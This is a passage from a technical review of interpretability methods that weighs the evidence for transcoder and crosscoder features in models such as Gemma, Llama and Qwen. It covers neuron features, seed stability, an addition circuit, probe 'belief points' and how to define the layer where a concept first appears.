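where φ is close to the identity for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The activation is strongly positive when x lies along g + u and strongly negative when x lies along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units with opposite output directions, which gives 20,480 units per layer in Gemma 3 4B.

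They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such matches are very unlikely to be chance, because even the best match among 20,480 random directions would typically have a cosine below 0.1.

Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of activations, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In the sparser of Google's two transcoders, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they account for 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of activations. Their share of activations rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over half in later ones. The table gives averages over each half of several models.

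| Transcoders | Share of activations, first half of layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, denser | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The rise with depth is clear in Gemma 3, weaker in Llama and the larger Qwen model, and reversed in the smallest Qwen model. The share in early layers also depends on how researchers initialise and train the transcoder, so the exact percentages reflect the transcoders as much as the MLPs.

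A similar decoder direction is not enough to show that a feature follows a neuron. In a sample of 301 feature-neuron pairs from Gemma 3 4B with a decoder cosine of at least 0.8, the median AUROC for predicting when the feature fires from the neuron's activation was 0.98 or more in layers 20 to 33, but 0.56 in layer 10, hardly better than chance. Most pairs with poor predictions had dissimilar encoders, which is why the definition requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

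Even a true neuron feature usually fires less often than the neuron it tracks. In layer 22, the median one fires about a third as often.

### Comparing slopes

Like the MLP, a transcoder has a Jacobian, or table of slopes. Each active feature with encoder direction e and decoder direction d contributes the matrix deᵀ, and the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of these. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

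alignment = Σᵢⱼ T(i, j) J(i, j) / (‖T‖ ‖J‖)

Here T is the transcoder's Jacobian and J is the MLP's. Comparing them is a stricter test than reconstruction, because two maps can produce matching outputs on ordinary text and still have very different slopes.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder has an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reach the same value, and all the other features together reach only about 0.05. An alignment of 0.3 isn't as bad as it looks, because a few dozen features can't reproduce the slopes of thousands of neurons. But keeping the same number of the MLP's most active neurons gives an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers.

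Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that only neuron features are faithful to the MLP. This seems right for the typical activity of layer 22, but the measure has little bearing on bigrams. They averaged over 64 passages of 128 tokens, or about 8,000 tokens. A phrase that just passes the frequency cut-off in the bigram test occurs about three times per million tokens, so it would probably not appear in these passages.

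Low alignment is also what we should expect if many neurons compute a feature jointly. Suppose N neurons are active, with input directions v₁, v₂, … and output directions w₁, w₂, …, all orthogonal and of length 1. The MLP's Jacobian is then the sum of the matrices wₙvₙᵀ. A feature that summarises their joint action has d = w₁ + w₂ + … and e = v₁ + v₂ + …, and its alignment with the MLP is

N / (N · √N) = 1/√N

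The alignment is 1 for a single neuron, 0.25 for 16 neurons and 0.1 for 100. The feature would describe the effect of small changes inaccurately, since a nudge along v₁ moves the MLP's output only along w₁. It could still accurately describe the neurons as firing together when the phrase is present. If the neurons' input directions overlapped, the alignment would be higher, so a low value is evidence against some joint computations but not all.

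### Retraining with a different seed

If a feature reflects something in the MLP, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should learn it too. SAEs often learn different features when only the starting point changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two 131,000-feature SAEs trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

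Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison for transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for TopK transcoders.

| Number of features | All features that recur | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
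|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 30% | 94% | 9% |
| 262,000 | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 2% | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features nearly always recur, but other features rarely do. Enlarging the transcoder from 262,000 features to a million adds fewer than 2,000 recurring ones.

The pattern is much weaker for transcoders that use JumpReLU instead of TopK. At 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore tracked no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what they are. Some could be phrase detectors. This exception matters because Google's transcoders, which did so well on the bigram test, also use JumpReLU. The most useful follow-up would be to train JumpReLU transcoders with different seeds on layers 0 to 5 and check whether the chosen bigram features recur.

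Features that fail to recur may also reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a separate group recurred in almost none. Together, these unstable features still occupied much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided it in different ways. If transcoders do this too, an unstable phrase feature could be an arbitrary slice of something the MLP really writes.

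The unstable features in GPT-2 mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of automatic descriptions of stable features, compared with 4.1% for unstable ones. This is mildly encouraging for bigram features, but it comes from an SAE on a different model, and an SAE's stability does not show which sublayer wrote the feature.

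### How far features move from their starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the random initial encoder directions of a TopK transcoder for layer 22 with the directions after training. For neuron features, the median cosine between the two was close to zero, so training had replaced the starting direction. For other features the median was 0.48, and many had cosines above 0.8. At a cosine of 0.48, almost a quarter of the encoder's squared length still lies along its random starting direction.

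This helps explain why so few of these features recur. It doesn't show that they detect nothing, because rare features get little training. The transcoder was trained on about 490 million tokens, in which a phrase at the frequency cut-off would occur roughly 1,500 times. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that firing frequency doesn't fully account for the difference between the two groups, but it could account for much of it. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that fired at all had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they tracked neurons.

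Starting weights can also align features with neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. The training objective evidently doesn't fully determine the encoder's direction. Neuron features are therefore convincing only when they emerge from a random start, as they did in the seed comparison.

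### Why the early layers are the hardest case

A transcoder provides the strongest evidence that an MLP creates a feature when the feature tracks a neuron, because we can then point to the part of the MLP that responds to the input and writes the output. The bigram features come from layers 0 to 5, where Gemma's features are least likely to track a neuron. Models also join the pieces of words in early layers, so transcoders provide the weakest evidence about the step that the split-word experiments in Llama 2 attribute to the MLP.

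The MLP may still compute phrases despite the lack of neuron matches. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from weight statistics that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers represent many more features than they have neurons. If so, an early MLP would compute "social security" through several neurons that each respond to many phrases, and no single neuron would match the transcoder's feature. But we'd see the same mismatch if the feature existed only in the transcoder. The comparisons of slopes, seeds and starting weights don't show which explanation is right either, since most of them come from layer 22.

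Another result suggests that much of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with their few dozen most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. These replacements reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. However, the correction was trained directly to match the original predictions, which gave the neurons an advantage. The comparison also averages over ordinary text, so rare phrases have little influence on the result.

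### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

The best example of a transcoder correctly describing an MLP's work comes from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where other experiments had already shown what the MLP does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied sums such as "6+8=" and questions such as which month is six months after August. The model uses the same mechanism for both. For the month question, it treats August as 8, computes 14, and converts the result to February.

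To find where this happens, they searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that control the answer. If a subspace holds the starting month, replacing its contents with those from another question should change the answer as if the month had changed. For months, weekdays and hours, this worked over 95% of the time just before the layer 18 MLP. Just after it, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the result worked nearly every time, so the MLP seems to combine the two numbers. For plain sums, replacing a number just before the MLP worked only about 60% of the time, so earlier layers may have done some of the combining.

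They then selected the 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the layer) that write most directly into the subspace for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

The neurons fall into groups that each represent the sum as an angle on a circle, with a period T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The position on the circle depends on terms such as

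cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

Each term on the right multiplies a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b, and a gated neuron likewise multiplies two readings of its input. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through their gate weights and the other through their up weights.

The two neurons with period 2 show most clearly that the computation is nonlinear. They track whether the sum is odd. This is the XOR of whether a is odd and whether b is odd, which no threshold on a weighted sum of those two facts could compute. Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

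Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders for this layer. In one with 131,000 features, 87 wrote mainly into the subspace for the sum, with the same periods as the neurons. Of these, 63 had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons and responded similarly to the neurons across different pairs of numbers. The table shows how accuracy on sums changed when the researchers subtracted each group's contribution from the MLP's output.

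| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that track neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | almost unchanged |

Removing all 87 features has nearly as much effect as removing the neurons, so the transcoder captures most of what the MLP contributes. The 24 features that don't track a neuron also contribute to the sum. Removing the other 63 causes a 19-point drop, and removing the 24 as well causes a further 45-point drop. Shabalin and Piotrowski dismiss the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But this could also happen if the two groups back each other up, or if the answer survives until the total signal becomes too weak.

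The swapping experiments showed that the MLP adds the numbers, and the transcoder could be checked against the neurons. The features alone would not have shown the addition. We have no such experiments or neurons for bigrams in early layers.

### A feature built from several neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe a case in which a transcoder seems to improve on the neurons. They asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three relevant neurons in layer 22 responded to the word, but none was specific to the colour. One also fired on words like "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". In one TopK transcoder, however, two features fired only on "red".

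The decoder of one of these features is approximately

0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (any colour) + 0.15 × (rid, rig or rip) + 0.09 × (letter R)

where each bracket stands for the output direction of a neuron that responds to those things. This combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The neurons' overlap identifies the colour: something that is either red or transparent, and is also a colour, is probably red. The feature gives this combination a single unit.

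A bigram feature could likewise be a readable summary of several neurons that each respond to many phrases. Broader statistics from layer 22 support this idea. When a transcoder feature fired, at least one of its second to fourth closest neurons was among the 128 most active about three quarters of the time, compared with the few percent expected by chance. Features that don't track one neuron therefore often have some connection to the active neurons.

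But "red" is a single example from an older transcoder. Google's transcoder had no separate "red" feature in the corresponding circuit, only features that track the three neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary and are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the "red" and bigram features. They also could not interpret combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons, which early layers may rely on.

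### A model whose MLP units are known

We could judge transcoders more confidently if we knew the right answer in advance, and Korznikov and colleagues built their sparse transformer for this purpose. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output on any token. That output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors, and most of the neurons appear to have a clear meaning.

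This setting is ideal for an SAE, which assumes that its data are sums of a few vectors from a fixed list, but the transcoder still came closer to the true vectors. It also did so when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the type of sparsity, so the result doesn't depend on the transcoder having exactly the same form as the MLP. Training the transcoder to predict the output from the input seems to rule out many decompositions that would meet an SAE's training objective.

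This is good evidence for preferring transcoders to SAEs when asking what an MLP computes, but weaker evidence that any given transcoder feature is real. The score compares each true vector with the closest learned one, so it measures how much of the MLP the transcoder recovers. It doesn't count learned features that match no true vector, which would include any bigram feature the transcoder invented. The transcoder also had exactly one feature per MLP neuron, while Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B have about 25.

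A second experiment on the same model is closer to the situation in Gemma's early layers. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. Each neuron in the copy contributed to the work of roughly 150 original neurons, and each original neuron's work was spread over about 20 neurons in the copy. Almost no correct feature of the copy would therefore track a single neuron. Training a transcoder on this copy and checking which of the transcoder's features match the 8,192 original neurons would show how often features that track no single neuron in the copy are real rather than artifacts of the transcoder.

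## Concepts that build up over several layers

Asking whether a layer's attention or its MLP created a feature assumes that one layer created it. That is plausible for a phrase like "social security", but a broader concept such as toxicity may build up over many layers. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first layer already respond to toxic words, yet by one measure the toxicity signal grows fastest in layer 22. Narrower features can also become active at different layers on different tokens. Whether a concept "first appears at layer L" therefore depends on which tokens we look at and what counts as appearing. It also depends on how we track features across layers, because some methods favour early layers.

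### Tracing a probe's score back to features

A linear probe detects a concept using a weighted sum of the residual stream's components. Palit, Draye and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). For each concept, they collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts and recorded the residual stream x at the last token of each text. The probe's direction θ is the difference between the two class averages, scaled to length 1, and its score on a text is θ · x.

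To explain the scores, they used cross-layer transcoders. Unlike an ordinary transcoder's features, a cross-layer transcoder's features read the input of one MLP but can contribute to the output of that MLP and every later one:

c(ℓ) = ReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ) + p(ℓ))

m̂(ℓ) = D(0→ℓ) c(0) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) c(ℓ) + q(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the input of layer ℓ's MLP, m̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction of that MLP's output, and D(j→ℓ) holds the vectors that layer j's features write at layer ℓ. If several MLPs in a row reinforce the same concept, one feature can represent this, whereas ordinary transcoders would need a copy of that feature in each layer.

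The tracing then works as it did for the citation feature in GPT-2 small, with θ in place of a later feature's encoder direction. If feature k fires at cₖ and writes dₖ(s) at layer s, its direct contribution to the score at the same position is

cₖ × Σₛ (dₖ(s) · θ)

where s runs from the feature's own layer to the probe's. For contributions from other positions, the method again holds attention patterns fixed.

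The table gives each concept's "belief point", roughly the layer where the average score on positive texts rises most, and the probe's accuracy on new texts at that layer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Concept | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | layer 22, 90.0% | layer 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | layer 21, 80.1% | layer 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | layer 15, 87.6% | layer 9, 76.5% |
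| Truthfulness | layer 14, 88.2% | layer 1, 55.2% |

Toxicity is readable long before its belief point. Probes on early layers already detect it in both models, and two features in layer 0 of Gemma carry much of the signal. Palit and colleagues describe one as firing on insults about mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. Each appears in about half of the prompts, and the presence of either shifts the predicted score by more than 17 points. (The average score at layer 22 is about 103.)

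The dataset may explain part of this. It pairs toxic sentences with detoxified versions, which Palit and colleagues say prevents the probe from relying on topic keywords. But detoxifying a sentence often means removing its swear words, so individual words could still separate the classes. The feature labels are also uncertain. The supposed slur feature also appears in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, where the paper describes it as a marker of that register.

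The other concepts are less tied to single words. The features that best predict the truthfulness score are mostly in the middle layers. One in layer 9 fires on place names, which is consistent with the dataset including false statements about where cities are. For sentiment, the features present in a prompt explain only 8% of the variance in scores at layer 21, perhaps because a review's sentiment depends on negation and metaphor. The reasoning probe distinguishes questions that take several steps from simple recall. Its clearest feature fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the probe may be detecting the form of the question. The paper's main text places this feature in layer 11, but its appendix gives the same examples for a feature in layer 0.

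When Palit and colleagues removed about 190 features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the next-token prediction, the score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's top prediction never changed. They removed features from all layers together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from layer 0.

### What the belief point measures

A concept can be readable at a layer because the residual stream has carried it there from a much earlier layer. Palit and colleagues introduced the belief point to find where the model is building the concept. They required the probe's accuracy at that layer to be within a few percentage points of its peak, so the belief point can't fall in an early layer where the concept is only partly readable.

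A score can rise without the concept becoming easier to read. If every entry of the residual stream doubled between two layers, the score would double too, but a probe with a suitable threshold would classify the same texts correctly. In many models, the norm of the residual stream does grow with depth. The belief point also uses only the positive texts, and if the score rises equally on the negative ones, the two classes are no easier to tell apart.

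The belief point is best read as the layer where a signal grows fastest, which may be far from where it starts. For truthfulness in Llama, the steepest rise is at layer 1, but the probe there is right only 55.2% of the time, so the model can hardly have formed the concept in a way that the probe can read. In Gemma, the average reasoning score at the belief point was negative on the prompts used for the removal experiments.

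### One dictionary for every layer

Separate SAEs make it hard to follow a feature through the model, because each has its own list of features. Layer-by-layer matching, as Laptev and colleagues did for Gemma, is one solution. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, instead trained a single TopK SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example:

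c(ℓ) = ReLU(TopK(Ex(ℓ) + p))

x̂(ℓ) = Dc(ℓ) + q

The matrices E and D are the same at every layer, so unit 500 has the same directions in layer 3 as in layer 10.

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was often active at only one layer on a given token, and that this layer differed from token to token. They had expected features to become active at some layer and stay active, because information tends to persist in the residual stream.

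To measure this, they described each feature's activity on a token as a distribution over layers:

P(ℓ | token t, feature j) = cⱼ(t, ℓ) / Σₘ cⱼ(t, m)

where m runs over all layers. Over 10 million tokens, the variance of a feature's layer was on average 54% to 88% of the variance for all features combined, depending on the model. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's total. Roughly 90% or more of the spread in where a feature is active therefore comes from differences between tokens.

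Some of these differences are probably real, like the different layers at which the year reached the citation's semicolon in GPT-2 small. But the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features per vector, so a feature can drop out because others have become stronger, even if its direction is still in the stream, or appear late because it was just below the cut-off in earlier layers.

The directions might also rotate gradually between layers, so that one concept needs different units at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a tuned lens, a set of trained affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) that translate each layer's vector into the coordinates of the last layer. With the lens, features stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The maps were trained to reproduce the model's predictions, so they may not align every feature's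 direction across layers.

### Features that fade and return

Some features seem to appear more than once. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained SAEs at individual layers of Pythia-12B and applied them to the other layers. They used the last token of each of about 26,000 exam questions on subjects from physics to law. Features from layers 0 and 2 were highly active in the early layers, faded through the middle of the model, and partly returned in the last layers. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layer, while those from layer 30 stayed active through the upper layers.

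Sawmya and colleagues suggest that both early and late layers represent details of particular tokens. This makes sense, since a model starts from the current token and ends by predicting the next one. A feature that disappears and later returns would then have two starting points, the layer where the model first represents a token and the later layer where it writes similar content to predict the next token.

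The SAEs are too coarse to establish this. Each has only 512 units, compared with 5,120 dimensions in the residual stream, and lets exactly one unit fire per vector. A concept that stays in the stream but is no longer the strongest would therefore seem to vanish. It would also seem to vanish if its direction rotated. Training a new probe for the same concept at each layer would show whether the information was gone.

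### Crosscoders and the size of a decoder

A crosscoder reads all the layers at once and describes them with one shared set of feature activations. Following the description by Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, it computes

c = TopK(ReLU(E₁x₁ + … + E_L x_L + p))

x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ)c + q(ℓ)

where x₁ to x_L are the residual streams of one token at L layers. (Their version applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of each token separately.) A feature has a single activation but a different decoder vector at each layer. Researchers often take the length of that vector as a measure of how strongly the feature is present there. If a feature's decoder is near zero up to layer 6 and long from layer 7 on, the natural reading is that the feature originates in layer 7.

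Demou and colleagues found that the decoders of standard crosscoders rarely show such a pattern. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. To measure how evenly a feature is spread across layers, they added up its decoder lengths and divided by the largest. The result is 1 if everything is in one layer and 8 if all layers are equal. In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7. When they zeroed the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time and applied the same formula to the changes in the feature's activation, the average was only about 2.

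Demou and colleagues conclude that most crosscoder features depend on one or two layers, even though their decoders write to more. A feature that the encoder reads from one layer may also exist in others. If a concept persists through eight layers, the encoder can detect it in any one of them, but the decoder has to write it in all eight.

The encoder can use a late layer to reconstruct an early one, which is a more serious problem for dating features. Suppose the stream at an early layer is au + bv, and an MLP later adds the direction w when a and b are both 1. Since sparsity favours using one unit instead of three, the crosscoder may learn a feature for the pair that writes u + v at the early layer and u + v + w at the later one. Its decoder length rises only from 1.41 to 1.73, although the AND doesn't exist at the early layer.

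To make features span more layers, Demou and colleagues tied the weights of different layers and randomly hid some layers during training. This roughly doubled the measure based on zeroing inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model classified 3,319 features as having a shared meaning, such as US states and cities, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. These features may be more useful for finding concepts, but they are no better for finding where a concept begins, because the training rewards features that depend on many layers.

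### Cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders avoid one of these problems because their features can't write to layers before the one they read. But they can place a computation too early. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a two-layer toy model with known weights. The inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and the model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first MLP has four neurons:

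e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Exactly one of e and f is 1 when a and b differ, and exactly one of g and h is 1 when c and d differ. The second MLP then computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both MLPs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had eight active features in the first layer, four of which each detect one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true. These four write i directly into the second layer's output. In the real model, i depends on e to h, and cutting the connection between the two MLPs breaks the computation. The transcoder therefore shows the answer first appearing one layer too early.

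The training objective encourages a single feature to write to several layers. If training limits only the number of active features, a feature that is already active can write to later layers without counting again toward the limit. Some versions also penalise the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Writing a vector of length 1 at two layers then adds √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty, whereas two separate features would add 2.

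A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but would need far too many features for most of what a language model computes. One commenter suggested testing other input values, where the transcoder and the toy model might give different answers. The researchers agreed this would be interesting but pointed out that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently.

Their evidence from real models is consistent with a shift towards early layers. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in a closely matched way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction came from features in layers 0 and 1 when a cross-layer transcoder was used. With ordinary transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly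 evenly across the layers. The Gemma comparison is less well controlled, because different teams trained the two sets of transcoders.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, saw a similar effect in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their transcoder keeps the 360 strongest features per token across the whole model, instead of ten in each layer. This lowered the unexplained share of the MLPs' outputs from 27.6% to 27.1%, and attribution graphs traced more of the model's predictions through features. Most of the extra features went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8 features on average despite being easy to reconstruct, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute the early surplus to the decoders, because an early feature can write to many later layers but counts only once toward the 360. The number of features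 that start at a layer therefore depends partly on how the transcoder is trained.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how far features write beyond their own layer. In an appendix to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and computed, for a feature that reads at layer ℓ,

ratio = Σ_{s>ℓ} ‖d(s)‖² / Σ_{s≥ℓ} ‖d(s)‖²

which is the share of its squared decoder length at later layers. Features that don't track a single neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group whose encoders match a neuron had ratios around 0.5.

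A high ratio doesn't by itself mean that the transcoder has misplaced anything. In Gemma, a feature that starts at layer 18 can write to eight layers, and if it wrote equally to all of them, its ratio would be 7/8, or 0.875. That could happen because several MLPs really are reinforcing one concept or because the transcoder skipped a step, so the layer where a feature reads is weak evidence of which MLP produces what it writes.

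This casts some doubt on the early features in the probe study, which probably used the same Gemma transcoder as the comparison above. Palit and colleagues found that from about layers 8 to 12 onwards, the attribution graphs for neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, and they inferred that a core of features forms early and persists. A transcoder that attributed later computation to early features would produce the same overlap. The evidence for an early toxicity signal is stronger because probes detect it without a transcoder.

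### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, separate old from new content before training the SAE. They fit an affine map from an earlier layer's residual stream x to a later layer's z, and train the later SAE only on the remainder:

r = z − (Ax + c)

Here A and c give the best prediction of z from x. Adding the SAE's reconstruction of r to this prediction recovers the full vector.

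No weighted sum of x can predict r, so this comes close to the strictest sense of "new". It also removes the look-alike, because if the layer adds nothing to the stream au + bv, the map predicts z perfectly, r is zero, and the SAE has nothing to merge.

If an MLP adds w when a and b are both 1, and a and b are independent, the remainder r along w depends on how common they are. When each holds on one token in a hundred, r is about 0.98 if both are present and at most about 0.01 in size otherwise, which is nearly a clean AND. When each holds on half of all tokens, r is +1/4 if a and b are equal and −1/4 if they differ, which is an XOR with the sign reversed. The SAE could therefore learn a feature for a different combination from the one the MLP computed.

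Poduval and colleagues tested the method on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and on several sets of layers spaced four, six or eight apart in Gemma 2 9B. The table compares it with ordinary SAEs, with ranges covering different numbers of active features for Pythia and different layer spacings for Gemma.

| | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: variance explained | 82–90% | 78–86% |
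| Pythia: average cosine with the closest other decoder direction, 80 active features | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Gemma: rise in loss when SAEs replace all chosen layers in one run | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

The residualized SAEs reconstruct less of the residual stream but preserve more of the model's predictions, and their features duplicate one another less. In Pythia, however, they were worse at removing an unwanted association without harming the rest.

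These results support the method as a way to replace several layers at once. Poduval and colleagues didn't trace where its features come from. With layers four or more apart, a new feature could have arisen anywhere in between. The map also uses only the vector at the same position, so anything attention copies from other positions can count as new. Fitting the map between a sublayer's input and output would be a more precise test. For an MLP, the remainder would then be just its nonlinear part.

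### When "first appears at layer L" is well defined

Saying where a concept "first appears" requires a fixed set of tokens and a fixed standard of readability. Let R(ℓ) be the share of the concept's variance on those tokens that the best linear probe trained at layer ℓ explains. The concept first appears at the lowest layer where R(ℓ) reaches some cut-off. Because each layer gets its own probe, a concept doesn't count as new when its direction rotates between layers. R also doesn't change if the residual stream vectors all grow by the same factor.

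The definition gives an answer if R reaches the cut-off anywhere, but the answer is informative only if R rises sharply. The table shows two made-up concepts.

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, sudden | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| R, gradual | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

For the sudden concept, any cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 gives layer 7. For the gradual one, a cut-off of 0.4 gives layer 7 and 0.8 gives layer 9, so it's better to report the whole curve than a single layer. We can still find how much each sublayer adds by measuring R before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP.

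A gradual curve can also be an average of sudden ones. If a concept appears abruptly at layer 5 on half of the tokens and at layer 10 on the rest, R rises in two steps. If it appeared at many different layers depending on the token, the rise would look smooth. The multi-layer SAE results suggest that this could be common. It may be true of toxicity, since a slur is recognisable from the word itself, while a hostile remark made of ordinary words is recognisable only from the whole sentence. Measuring R separately for these two kinds of text would show whether toxicity builds up over twenty layers or appears suddenly at different layers in different texts.
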